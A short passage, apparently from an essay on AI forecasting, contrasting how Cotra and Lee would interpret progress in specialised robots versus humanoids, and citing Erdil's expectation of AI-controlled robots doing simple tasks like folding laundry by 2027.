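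Cotra and Lee would interpret a boom in specialised robots differently. Cotra would count any automation of chip plants or power stations as progress, whatever the machines looked like. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with machines bolted to the floor and hire a person for the rest, so he would take fast progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra's count of the people needed could resolve the disagreement. If specialised machines reduced it from tens of millions to a few thousand, the shortage of humanoids would hardly matter. If it stopped falling at a few million, Lee would have been right that the last few percent of the work still needed people.

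Erdil expects that by 2027, AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.
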